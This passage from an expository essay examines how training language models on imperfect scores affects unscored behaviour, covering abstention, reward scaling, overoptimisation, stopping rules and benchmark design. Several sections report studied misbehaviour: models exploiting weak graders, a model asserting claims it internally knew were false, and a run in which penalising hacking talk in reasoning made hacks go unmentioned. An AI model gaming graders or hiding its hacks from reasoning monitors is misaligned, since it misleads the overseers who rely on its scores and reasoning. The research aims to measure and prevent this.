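| BoxNet, Gemma | 9.1 and 7.3 | 16.0 and 30.0 |

The AIME figures for many attempts depend on a few problems. Qwen's fall on AIME 2024 comes from two problems, one of which the original model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Its rise on AIME 2025 comes from two others, one of which the trained model solved 24 times and the other once. Neither change is distinguishable from chance in Cheng and colleagues' statistical test. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes from a run on another 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can solve. In that run, Pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem in 30.

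The evidence for the narrowing itself is firmer. Cheng and colleagues sorted responses to 240 questions by solution method. Over 16 attempts at each question, the original Qwen used an average of 3.24 methods and the trained one 2.66, a decrease of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method that the original had not used in its 16 attempts at the same question. The original would probably have used some of those methods if it had made more attempts.

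A small net change in the number of problems a model can solve can result from much larger gains and losses. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters lost the ability to solve 6.3% of all the problems tested and newly solved 5.4% of them, averaged over five maths benchmarks.

The choice of training problems seems to matter a great deal. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) restricted updates to problems that the model had failed in all eight initial attempts, and Pass@256 rose. Updates on easier problems could lower it. The earlier stages of training matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning straight from a pretraining checkpoint raised success rates with both one attempt and 32. After the model had imitated solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly made its existing solutions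 more reliable.

Tool-using agents can show the reverse of the pattern usually seen in mathematics. On one category of tasks in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained agent was slightly behind on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but 4 points ahead with 64 attempts.

Part of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds ability is about what counts as a new ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without outside exploration, this training mainly reweights what the model can already produce. But no finite sample can show that a solution was impossible before training. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of nearly 0.3%. Raising that rate to 50% would strictly be reweighting, but anyone using the model would see it as a new ability.

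For the multitask question, how people will use the model matters more. A user who takes the first answer benefits when success on one attempt rises, but one who generates thousands of candidate proofs and checks them by computer may prefer the model with more variety, which the training reward didn't count.

### Guessing when "I don't know" earns nothing

Suppose a model has a chance q of answering a question correctly. The grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Answering earns q on average and abstaining earns nothing, so answering pays whenever q is above zero. If a wrong answer costs p, answering earns

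q − p·(1 − q)

The expected score from answering is positive only when q, the chance of being right, is greater than p/(1 + p), where p is the penalty for a wrong answer. Answering is therefore worthwhile above a 50% chance of being right if the penalty is 1, above 75% if it is 3, and above 90% if it is 9.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never optimal under right-or-wrong grading. Whatever a test-taker believes about which answers the grader will accept, at least one answer has some chance of scoring.

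Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of 40 harder ones. If it answers all 100, it gets 58 right and 42 wrong on average. If it abstains on the harder ones, it averages 54 right and 6 wrong. When only correct answers count, guessing scores higher, 58 to 54, despite producing seven times as many errors. When each wrong answer also loses a point, abstaining scores higher, 48 to 16.

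An ordinary model can learn to guess during training without making this calculation. Among several attempts at one problem, a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does, so answering correlates positively with reward and updates favour guessing. If the problem is too hard for the model, every attempt scores zero and there is no update. The model can still learn to guess on such problems through updates from similar-looking ones.

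A grader can also discourage guessing by rewarding "I don't know". Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested such a reward on school mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. Answering would therefore score higher on average as long as the reward for "I don't know" was below 70.1% of the reward for a right answer. Below that threshold, the model never gave up answering. Far enough above it, the model ended up answering at most 20% of problems, so it declined many that it could have solved.

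Other studies have measured the effect of reasoning training without such a reward. *AbstentionBench* (2025) followed Tülu, a model with published checkpoints from each stage of training. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks made it worse at recognising when not to answer, though on questions that lacked necessary information, it had already become much worse during supervised fine-tuning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found a decline after reasoning training, partly because the models kept reasoning even after they had identified what was missing.

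A model can give more wrong answers without knowing less. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that stronger models trained this way attempted many more factual questions, so it compares accuracy on the questions both models attempted. In the 100-question example, the guesser is right on 58% of its attempts and the cautious model on 90%, but they do equally well on the 60 questions they both answer.

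Calibration is a related quality. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics became more accurate on AIME 2024, but a measure of its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than imitation did but left the model overconfident, while imitation gave much better calibration. On forgetting, reinforcement learning usually does better than imitation. Calibration results also depend on the test, because a model that is always confident looks well calibrated on easy questions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports such a case on a test of common sense.

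These losses depend on what the reward measures. *Beyond Binary Rewards* added a reward for calibration, and both accuracy and calibration improved during training. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for declining unanswerable questions and saying what was missing. The model improved at both and still did well on answerable questions. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

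Bottman and Oblomkov also found a case in which a model stopped reporting something it could still detect. They trained a model on logic puzzles and rewarded it for claiming, without proof, that a statement followed from the rules. The model learned to make the claim even when it was false. On the easier puzzles, a simple classifier they had fitted before this training could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity.

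### Where harm and benefit tend to occur

Harm to an unscored behaviour is easiest to predict when that behaviour is another possible response to the training prompts. The possible responses to a prompt share a fixed total probability, so making an answer more likely leaves less probability for "I don't know", and making a common method more likely leaves less for a rare one. A reward for correct answers never favours abstaining, and it gives no extra credit for using a rare method.

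Training on one task has tended to improve abilities on other prompts when the two tasks share a method, as mathematics and coding do. It has also helped when the starting model did badly because it lacked a habit that training supplied, which may explain much of Qwen's improvement on CoQA. Performance has often fallen on tasks that need a brief or exact form of response, after imitation at a high learning rate, and when later training changed neurons that an earlier skill relied on.

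Few of the experiments varied one of these conditions while holding the others fixed. The evidence is strongest for the learning rate in imitation training, the difficulty of the training problems and the reward for "I don't know", because researchers changed each of those directly. The effect of the starting model is harder to isolate. Qwen's and Gemma's scores on planning and tool use moved in opposite directions after training on the same problems, but the two models differed in architecture, pretraining data and amount of prior instruction training.

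## Choosing how strongly to train on the score

A school board that takes Holmström and Milgrom's advice can weaken the teacher's incentive by changing one number in the contract. In the most common training methods, changing the reward for a passing attempt has no effect, even though that reward looks similar to the number in the contract.

### Why a bigger reward may change nothing

When three of eight attempts pass and a pass earns 1, the common method of comparing attempts within a group gives each pass a weight of +1.29 in the update and each failure −0.77. If a pass earns 10 instead, the average is 3.75 and the standard deviation is 4.84, so each pass gets (10 − 3.75)/4.84, which is still +1.29, and each failure still gets −0.77. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of ten, and it would also cancel a cut to 0.01.

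The proportions between rewards still matter. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained coding models with 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for code that passes. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, four compile but fail, and two don't compile. Their weights in the update are +1.71, −0.45 and −0.81. Multiplying both rewards by ten doesn't change these weights. Multiplying only the reward for passing by ten changes what the model learns more than how strongly it is trained. The weights become +1.73, −0.56 and −0.60, so code that compiles but fails gets almost the same weight as code that doesn't compile.

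A KL penalty can make the reward's size matter again. If the run subtracts the penalty from the reward before dividing by the spread, multiplying the reward by ten makes the penalty count for a tenth as much relative to the reward. If it adds the penalty after dividing, the balance stays the same. Even without the division, the reward's size may not matter. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wrote that rescaling the rewards would probably not have affected their runs, because their optimiser, Adam, adjusts for the overall size of the updates. Most of those runs had no KL penalty.

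### What a laboratory can adjust instead

The simplest way to train harder on a score is to make more updates, or larger ones. A KL penalty works against this by limiting how far the policy moves. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it acted much like stopping early. Runs with a stronger penalty settled sooner, but at any given KL distance their true quality was no better than that of runs without one. (They warn that this result may depend on their settings.)

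The share of training data given to the scored task is the closest equivalent to how a teacher divides class time. If coding tests supply a fifth of the prompts in a run of 10,000 updates, the model gets about 2,000 updates' worth of practice on them. Halving that share frees about 1,000 updates' worth of practice for other tasks, which halving the length of the run would not do.

A laboratory can also put pressure on a score without any training, by sampling n responses and keeping the one that scores highest. This best-of-n selection moves the distribution of responses by a KL distance of

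log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL distance is 1.2 for 8 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000, so each further unit of distance takes many more samples. These figures aren't comparable with the KL distance of a trained model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used a much larger KL distance than best-of-n to get the same improvement.

### How quality can fall while the score rises

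Gao and colleagues studied how true quality changes as a model is optimized more strongly for an imperfect score. Asking people to judge quality at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on preference labels from this model, then used the smaller ones to score a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. They treated the large reward model's score as the true quality, which they could measure at any point.

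With d as the square root of the KL distance, the gain in true quality followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d·(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d)

α describes how much quality improves at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. Both depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak for best-of-n at d = α/(2β), half the distance at which the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), about 37% of that distance. A laboratory that waits until quality is back at its starting level has therefore gone far past the best point.

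The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start of training, because its slope there is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

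Two kinds of error in the score explain the shape. The first is random noise. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, and both follow a bell curve, only half of any gain in the score is real, but quality keeps rising. The second is systematic error, and quality falls only when optimisation reaches responses where the score is wrong in this way. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned from ordinary answers that longer is better. Selecting for length helps for a while, then produces answers that are far too long.

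Larger reward models and more preference data delayed or softened the decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far to train with a given amount of data. In their model, the useful KL distance grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons between responses, so ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 to it. Their experiments used 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable quality grew about as slowly as they predicted, though a slightly different formula fitted almost as well. The result applies to learned reward models. It gives no rule for setting the limit when the score comes from software tests, because those aren't built from preference comparisons.

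### When the KL penalty gives no protection

A KL penalty depends on the average change in a model's behavior, so a large change to a very rare behavior can add almost nothing to the penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this matters when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger.

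Suppose one response in a million gets a mistaken reward of 1,000. A policy that gives this response one time in a hundred raises its average reward by 10, at a KL distance of 0.08. Suppose also that one response in ten billion gets a mistaken reward of 100,000. Giving that response one time in 10,000 also adds 10 to the average, at a KL distance of about 0.001. The other responses hardly change, so quality doesn't improve. If the chance of an error of size t fell as e⁻ᵗ instead, adding 10 to the average in this way would take a KL distance of about 10, however large the error was.

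Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would necessarily find these policies, and they found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two public reward models they examined. An automated search for high-scoring text found sequences so improbable that producing one of them 1% of the time would have required a KL distance of 13 for a reward gain of 0.03.

Pass-or-fail grading prevents one response with an extreme score from dominating the average, because no response can score higher than a pass. However, an exploit that passes still scores as high as a legitimate solution.

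### A geometric case for stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why training on a score can suddenly start to hurt the true goal. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in that space. If the score's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true goal's, moving in the score's direction improves both at first. Once the point reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, and the movement that still raises the score may make performance on the true goal worse.

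For example, let x be how correct an answer is, up to 1, and y how padded it is, up to 2. The score is x + y/2 and true quality is x − y/2. Following the steepest increase in score from (0, 0) leads to (1, 0.5), where quality is 0.75. Correctness is then at its limit, so only more padding can raise the score. Increasing padding to 2 raises the score from 1.25 to 2 and lowers quality from 0.75 to 0.

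There is some warning of this in how fast the score rises, which is 1.12 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.5 on the second. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a run can stop safely once this rate falls below the sine of θ times the length of the score's vector, where θ is the largest angle that might separate the score from the goal. In the example, the angle is 53 degrees and the threshold is 0.89, so the rule stops the run at (1, 0.5).

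They tested the idea in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent must cross. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. The average loss of true reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. The rule often stops too early because it guards against the worst goal consistent with θ, and most goals aren't that bad.

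Nobody can calculate these distances exactly for a large language model, and estimating θ requires an independent way to judge the model's work. The warning sign may still be useful, because when the policy keeps moving but the score hardly rises, the easy improvements have probably run out.

### What happens under tests and checklists

Graders that run tests or use checklists don't all produce the same curve. Zhang ran the experiment with weak Python tests for 800 updates, twice the original number, and the share of wrong programs that passed still didn't grow.

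Deng and colleagues used grading that was easier to exploit. In 325 training runs, they trained two Qwen models, of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems that a model could pass by exploiting a weakness in the grading. They defined the onset of hacking as the first update at which at least half the attempts were exploits. A model that exploited the grader more often before training didn't always reach this point sooner.

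Sampling more attempts per prompt and putting easy problems first are both ordinary choices, and both made the onset earlier. If an exploit appears once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing one, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Deng and colleagues suggest that putting easy problems first leaves the late part of the run with hard problems, where correct solutions are too rare to compete with exploits. They used a simulator to help choose four other orderings, which delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orderings of the same problems. The number of updates that is safe can therefore differ from run to run.

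Repeated runs with identical settings also differed a good deal, so a single pilot run is a poor guide to when hacking will start. When the researchers used five real runs to estimate the typical onset in five others with the same settings, the error averaged 24%. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, was off by 11% on runs of the larger one.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer medical and science questions, using another language model to grade each answer against a checklist. With a weak grader, the score kept rising until the end of the medical run, but results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by update 450. With a stronger grader, HealthBench results were still improving at the last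 checkpoint.

The researchers also used three stronger models to check whether answers met the checklist items that the grader had just begun to credit. In the medical run with the weak grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. How strongly a laboratory can safely train therefore depends heavily on the grader, and improving the grader may let it train for longer.

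Looking at the score more closely won't reveal the peak. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that even a complete record of a run can't show whether the grader is accepting wrong answers. If every accepted answer had been right, the prompts, responses, scores and gradients would have been exactly the same. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information about correctness.

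Moya and colleagues also trained a small model on a digit-replacement task whose grader checked only the last two digits. By the end of training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The task was designed to make it easy to get wrong answers accepted, with misleading hints in the prompts and earlier training that included wrong answers the grader would accept. Their simulations of a simpler learner are more informative about the shape of the curve. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness improved throughout. When 30% were wrong, it rose and then fell, and when half were wrong, it fell from the beginning.

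### What weaker training costs

For a model, following the 1991 advice to weaken incentives means staying closer to where it started, faults included. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give an example with two possible answers to a political question. The original model gives a slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values them at 1 and 2. Training on those values with a penalty weight of 1 raises the neutral answer only to 23%. Tripling the difference in reward raises it to 69%. (This method doesn't divide by the spread, so the size of the reward matters.)

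Training less also means learning less of what the score measures well. Reflection AI reports that Beam kept improving across its tests as the company spent more computing power on reinforcement learning, with no sign of levelling off. Tests that a developer chooses may favour what it trained for, but at least some of that improvement is probably real. If Reflection AI had stopped training halfway for fear of side effects, it would have given up a good deal of ability.

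At each point, the decision whether to continue training depends on a comparison like the one in the numerator of the optimal pay formula. More training is worthwhile if the gain in the measured ability is worth more than the loss in the others. If training also improves the others, as maths training sometimes does for coding, that is a reason to train harder than the gain in the score alone would justify.

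Holmström and Milgrom's case for a flat wage depends partly on even the smallest bonus causing the contractor to spend all their hours on meeting the deadline. With a KL penalty, however, a small reward changes the policy only slightly. If higher-scoring responses to a prompt also tend to be better, a little training on the score improves quality, so the best training strength is above zero even if strong training would be disastrous.

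Not training on the score at all is right when this correlation is zero or negative from the start, as it was for the coding model whose passing solutions were tricks more often than its failing ones. It is also right when the model already does the measured task well enough, because more training would add little and could make the model worse. The decision is harder when the score looks useful but nobody can check the work independently. Training may help, but the laboratory won't know when it stops helping. If bad work would do serious harm, the laboratory should develop an independent check before training.

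### Finding the turning point

Before the run, the laboratory should choose a held-out measure, which is a judgement of the model's work that is not used in the reward. For a coding model, this could be the share of patches that experienced maintainers would accept on tasks outside the training set. The laboratory should also write down how many patches the maintainers will review and how large a fall in that share will count as a decline, so that it is less tempting to explain away the first bad result.

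The held-out measure must be able to detect problems that the grader misses. Even with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges who assessed the answers as a whole preferred the original. The trained model covered more of the listed points but was less accurate and less concise, which a better grader using the same checklist would have missed.

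Checking the starting model is also worthwhile and takes little compute. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task before training and noted which passed the weak tests but failed stronger ones. The tasks with the most such solutions were largely the ones on which training later rewarded wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

The laboratory then trains at several strengths. It can compare several lengths of training by saving checkpoints from one run, though if the learning rate falls toward the end, a halfway checkpoint may not match the result of a run half as long. Other settings, such as the KL penalty or the share of data, need separate runs. Because hacking can start at different times in identical runs, the laboratory should repeat the runs with the settings that look best.

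Plotting the held-out measure against the score shows whether further gains in the score are buying anything. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Updates | Patches that pass the tests (%) | Patches maintainers would accept (%) | Change in acceptance per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | – |
| 100 | 52 | 37 | +0.58 |
| 200 | 61 | 42 | +0.56 |
| 400 | 70 | 45 | +0.33 |
| 800 | 78 | 44 | −0.13 |
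| 1,600 | 85 | 36 | −1.14 |

Acceptance peaks at 400 updates, though someone who saw only the test results would choose the last checkpoint. The last column shows the benefit shrinking even before the peak. If maintainers review 400 patches from each checkpoint, each percentage has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so 45% and 44% are indistinguishable. The fall to 36% is probably real, since it is more than twice the standard error of the difference. The checkpoint at 400 is the sensible choice because training longer takes more compute and doesn't visibly raise acceptance.

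Stopping at 400 updates, where acceptance peaks, is right because acceptance here represents the quality of the whole job. If the third column instead showed a separate ability, such as explaining code to beginners, and a point of each ability were worth the same, the totals for the last three checkpoints would be 115, 122 and 121, and stopping at 800 updates would be best. Stopping at 400 would be better only if a point of explanation were worth more than eight times as much as a point of the other ability.

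Best-of-n selection can go through the same procedure, with the number of candidates in place of the number of updates.

A held-out measure becomes less reliable with use, even if no model trains on it. Picking the highest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints inflates the result by nearly 4 points on average if the standard error is 2.5 points. Picking the best of several private versions inflates leaderboard scores in the same way. If staff then use the same 400 tasks to choose data, settings and graders, they select for performance on those tasks in particular.

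The remedy is to keep a second set of tasks that nobody consults until the choice is final. If the chosen model does about as well on it as on the first set, the first set is still usable. If it does clearly worse on tasks of similar difficulty, the first set is no longer usable, and the laboratory needs new tasks before the next run. The second set has then been used too, so a laboratory that trains often will need a steady supply of new tasks.

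## Changing the measure or dividing the work

Training less on a score limits the side effects, but the model also learns less from it. Holmström and Milgrom stressed that pay is only one way to influence an agent. An employer can also change what it measures, forbid some activities or give different tasks to different people. These remedies have counterparts in AI, but one that changes how a laboratory behaves may have no effect on a model in training.

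### Reweighting the items

Most benchmarks report a plain average, which gives every item the same weight. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) uses the multitask model to work out better weights. In its version, a designer publishes a weighted score, and a laboratory responds by deciding how much to spend on pretraining, imitation and reinforcement learning.

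With a single item, let v be its weight in the score and w its value to society. Let x be its improvability, which is how far the laboratory raises the item's result for each unit of weight. The laboratory then improves the result by x·v. That is worth w·x·v to society and costs the laboratory ½·x·v². If the result has noise of variance s and the laboratory's risk aversion is r, risk costs a further ½·r·s·v². The best weight maximises

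w·x·v − ½·x·v² − ½·r·s·v²

Setting the slope to zero gives

v = x·w / (x + r·s)

The best weight for an item with improvability 2 and value 1 is 0.67 if the risk-weighted noise r·s is 1, and 0.33 if it is 4. Without noise, the weight equals the value.

With many items, v and w become lists and the rule becomes

v* = (M + r·S)⁻¹·M·w

Here S contains the variances and covariances of the noise, and M gives the amount by which adding weight to each item raises the results on all of them.

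Haupt and colleagues then estimated value, improvability and noise for items in OLMES, a standard set of multiple-choice benchmarks that includes MMLU. They based value on a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over and where they wanted people to stay involved. A language model matched each item to the five kinds of work it most resembled. Few items resembled work in which workers welcomed both automation and AI assistance, and such work received only 6% of the total weight in the automation ranking. All 52 mathematics items in the sample ranked below at least one general-knowledge item on both counts.

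To measure improvability, they compared versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that had received different amounts of each kind of training. Imitation was the most efficient way to improve half of the items, reinforcement learning about a third, and pretraining 14%. Items in the pretraining group took a median of 29 times as many resources to improve as those in the imitation group. They estimated noise from repeated pretraining runs of a much smaller model. After adjusting for difficulty, HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test whose wrong options look plausible to weak models, was about three times as noisy as MMLU.

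Haupt and colleagues' formula for weighting items favors easily improved items more than equal weights do. This conflicts with their suggestion that equal weights steer laboratories toward items that imitation can improve easily and that better weights would reduce this distortion. Suppose two items have the same value, 1, and the same risk-weighted noise, 1, but improvabilities of 2 and 0.5. Equal weights of 1 produce improvements of 2 and 0.5, a ratio of four to one. The formula gives the items weights of 0.67 and 0.33, which produce improvements of 1.33 and 0.17, a ratio of eight to one. This greater concentration may well be efficient.

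The formula also counts any rise in an item's result as a benefit. The result on an item with leaked answers is very easy to improve, so unless someone lowers the item's value by hand, the formula gives it more weight than a similar item that a model has to solve.

The audit is a demonstration and doesn't produce a usable set of weights. It considers only workers' preferences and leaves out consumers, students and safety. Its models are far smaller than current ones. Haupt and colleagues don't choose a value for r, which the final weights require. They also estimated each item's improvability separately, so the audit leaves out how training for one item affects the others. Maths questions could bear little resemblance to people's work and still be worth training on if they improve a model's coding.

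The more basic limit is that the list of values covers only existing items, so the model leaves out any ability that no item tests. One could add such an ability as an item with infinite noise, which is how Holmström and Milgrom derived equation 7. The formula then gives the untested ability no weight but lowers the weight of any item that competes with it. With one tested and one untested ability, the formula reduces to equation 7. But the designer would have to know what the untested ability is worth and how training for the test affects it, and someone who knew that much could probably write a test for it.

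Laboratories face a similar choice of weights when they combine several scores into one reward. Ordinary training is risk-neutral, so r is zero and the formula sets the weights equal to the values.

### Hiding the test

A benchmark designer who can't test everything may still be able to keep developers uncertain about which tasks will be tested. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game between an evaluator and a developer, each of whom knows about only some of the tasks that matter to society. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and score them. The developer then picks a model, and the evaluator runs the test.

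If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer chooses the model that does best on them, regardless of how it performs on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that any such test could lead the developer to choose the wrong model. A model that doesn't get the top score could excel at an omitted task that matters a great deal. Society would then prefer that model, but the developer would have no reason to build it. This is a worst-case result, and a fixed test can still work well if training for it also improves what it omits. In India, for example, the bonuses for maths and language also improved performance in science.

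Suppose the evaluator has tests of six abilities, while the developer knows of ten that customers need. If the evaluator publishes its six tests, the developer trains for those. If it announces only that it will draw one of its tests at random, and the developer thinks any of the ten abilities might come up, the developer has a reason to train for all ten, including those the evaluator can't test and may never have thought of.

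Secrecy matters more here than chance. A developer who knew which six tests the evaluator held would expect a random draw to give, on average, the mean score on the six, so the best response would be the same as if the evaluator had published all six and averaged the scores. Any benefit from the random draw depends on what the developer believes might be on the test.

Truong and colleagues put a limit on how much society can lose when those beliefs are wrong. Let B be the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. The loss is at most

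4·B·(distance between the developer's beliefs and society's needs)

The distance is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The loss is an average of differences that are each at most B, so it can't exceed B. The limit is therefore useful only when the distance is below 0.25.

For example, suppose ten abilities matter equally, and the developer believes the evaluator will test one of eight of them, each with the same probability. The distance is 0.2. With scores from 0 to 100, the formula allows a loss of up to 80 points. The real loss can't exceed 20 points, because the developer does as well as possible on average across the eight abilities, and the other two make up only a fifth of what matters. If the developer believed only seven abilities could be tested, the distance would be 0.3 and the formula would allow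 a loss of the full 100 points.

### How a hidden test wears out

A score from one random task is too noisy to rank models. If a model's results have a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, so does a one-task score, while an average over ten tasks has a standard deviation of about 9.5. But publishing ten tasks after each round also gives the developer ten times as much information about what the evaluator tends to test.

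Truong and colleagues work out the effect for a developer who knows about every task, starts with accurate beliefs about what society needs, and updates them after each draw. After m draws from a universe of N tasks, the loss is at most

4·B·m / (m + N)

This is below B only while m is less than a third of N. With 400 tasks, the guarantee lasts for 13 rounds at ten draws a round, or 133 rounds at one draw a round. Truong and colleagues say the loss approaches 4B over time, but only the upper limit on the loss does. The formula shows that the guarantee disappears, not that a developer will exploit what it has learned.

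Their remedy is for the evaluator to keep learning too. It can shift the test toward gaps found through users' reports of failures or audits of which languages and kinds of reasoning the test neglects. What the developer learned in earlier rounds then becomes outdated. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The tasks drew on eight underlying skills, and the evaluator's tests covered only four of them at first. Without corrections, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. When the evaluator revised 10% or 20% of its task distribution each round, the loss rose for a while and then fell.

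The simulated developer has a fixed capacity to divide between skills, so improving one always takes capacity from another. The simulation therefore assumes crowding out, which is only a possibility in the 1991 model. If skills help each other, the loss should be smaller. The rates of correction may also be optimistic. Truong and colleagues note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

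Private tests also make scores harder for outsiders to check, so the public has to trust that no laboratory had advance knowledge of the test. Some laboratories would presumably like that knowledge, since laboratories adjust to public tests.

### Keeping the pay formula uncertain

An employer can also reveal every task but not how much each will count. As early as 1830, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they couldn't know which part the examiners would choose. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses when withholding the weights works.

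Their agent has two tasks and privately knows which is easier. The employer wants the agent to balance the two, so it commits to deciding by coin toss, after the work is done, which task earns the higher rate.

Suppose the rates are 3 per hour for one task and 1 for the other, and the agent has ten hours. Spending all ten on one task earns 30 or 10, depending on the coin. Splitting the hours evenly earns 20 for certain. The average is 20 either way, so an agent who doesn't mind risk will do whichever task is easier, while one who dislikes risk has a reason to split the hours.

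The employer has to compensate the agent for bearing more risk, so the coin toss isn't always worthwhile. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract does better if the agent has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer doesn't need much balance. Uncertainty is most useful when the agent only slightly prefers one task and strongly dislikes risk, and when the work loses much of its value if either part is missing.

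Laboratories meet the condition about private knowledge, because they know better than any evaluator which abilities they can improve with little effort. Their attitude to risk is less clear. A laboratory worried about an embarrassing launch might balance its effort, but one that gains mainly from first place may prefer to gamble by specialising. If it takes 25 points to win in the example above, the even split never wins and the gamble wins half the time. Random weights could then encourage specialisation.

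Tossing a coin between two graders has no such balancing effect on a model in ordinary training. The training objective is the average reward, so the coin toss is equivalent to averaging the two scores. Uncertain weights also can't protect an ability that has no measure, because both tasks in the economic model have one.

### Adding a measure

The most direct remedy is to measure what was missing. In the worked example with substitutes, where k is 0.5 and both kinds of teaching are worth 1 per unit, the best bonus on basic skills alone gave a joint surplus of 2.17. If the school board could also measure higher-order thinking perfectly, it would pay 1 per unit of each. The teacher would put 1.33 units into both, and the surplus would rise to 2.67. With the new measure, the board could safely pay a higher bonus for basic skills, because that bonus would no longer draw effort away from unpaid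 work.

Changing the measure can work for language models when the new score checks the behaviour itself. For example, rewarding a model for declining unanswerable questions taught it to decline them. A score that checks only a sign of the behaviour can move the problem somewhere less visible.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

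If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted hacking terms would have reported a large improvement even though silent hacks had quadrupled.

In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which supports Google's view that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. The quoted figures compare the start of the run with the end, so they can't show whether the penalty made hacking itself more or less common than it would have been without it.

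The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how a penalty on openness could both help and harm. In this invented example, a hard problem has few honest solutions. Passing adds 1 to the reward, discussing a hack subtracts 1, and the incentive strength is 5.

| Kind of attempt | Before training (%) | After training, no penalty on openness (%) | After training, with the penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
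| Honest solution | 1 | 9 | 38 |
| Openly discussed hack | 8 | 75 | 2 |
| Silent hack | 1 | 9 | 38 |
| Failure | 90 | 6 | 23 |

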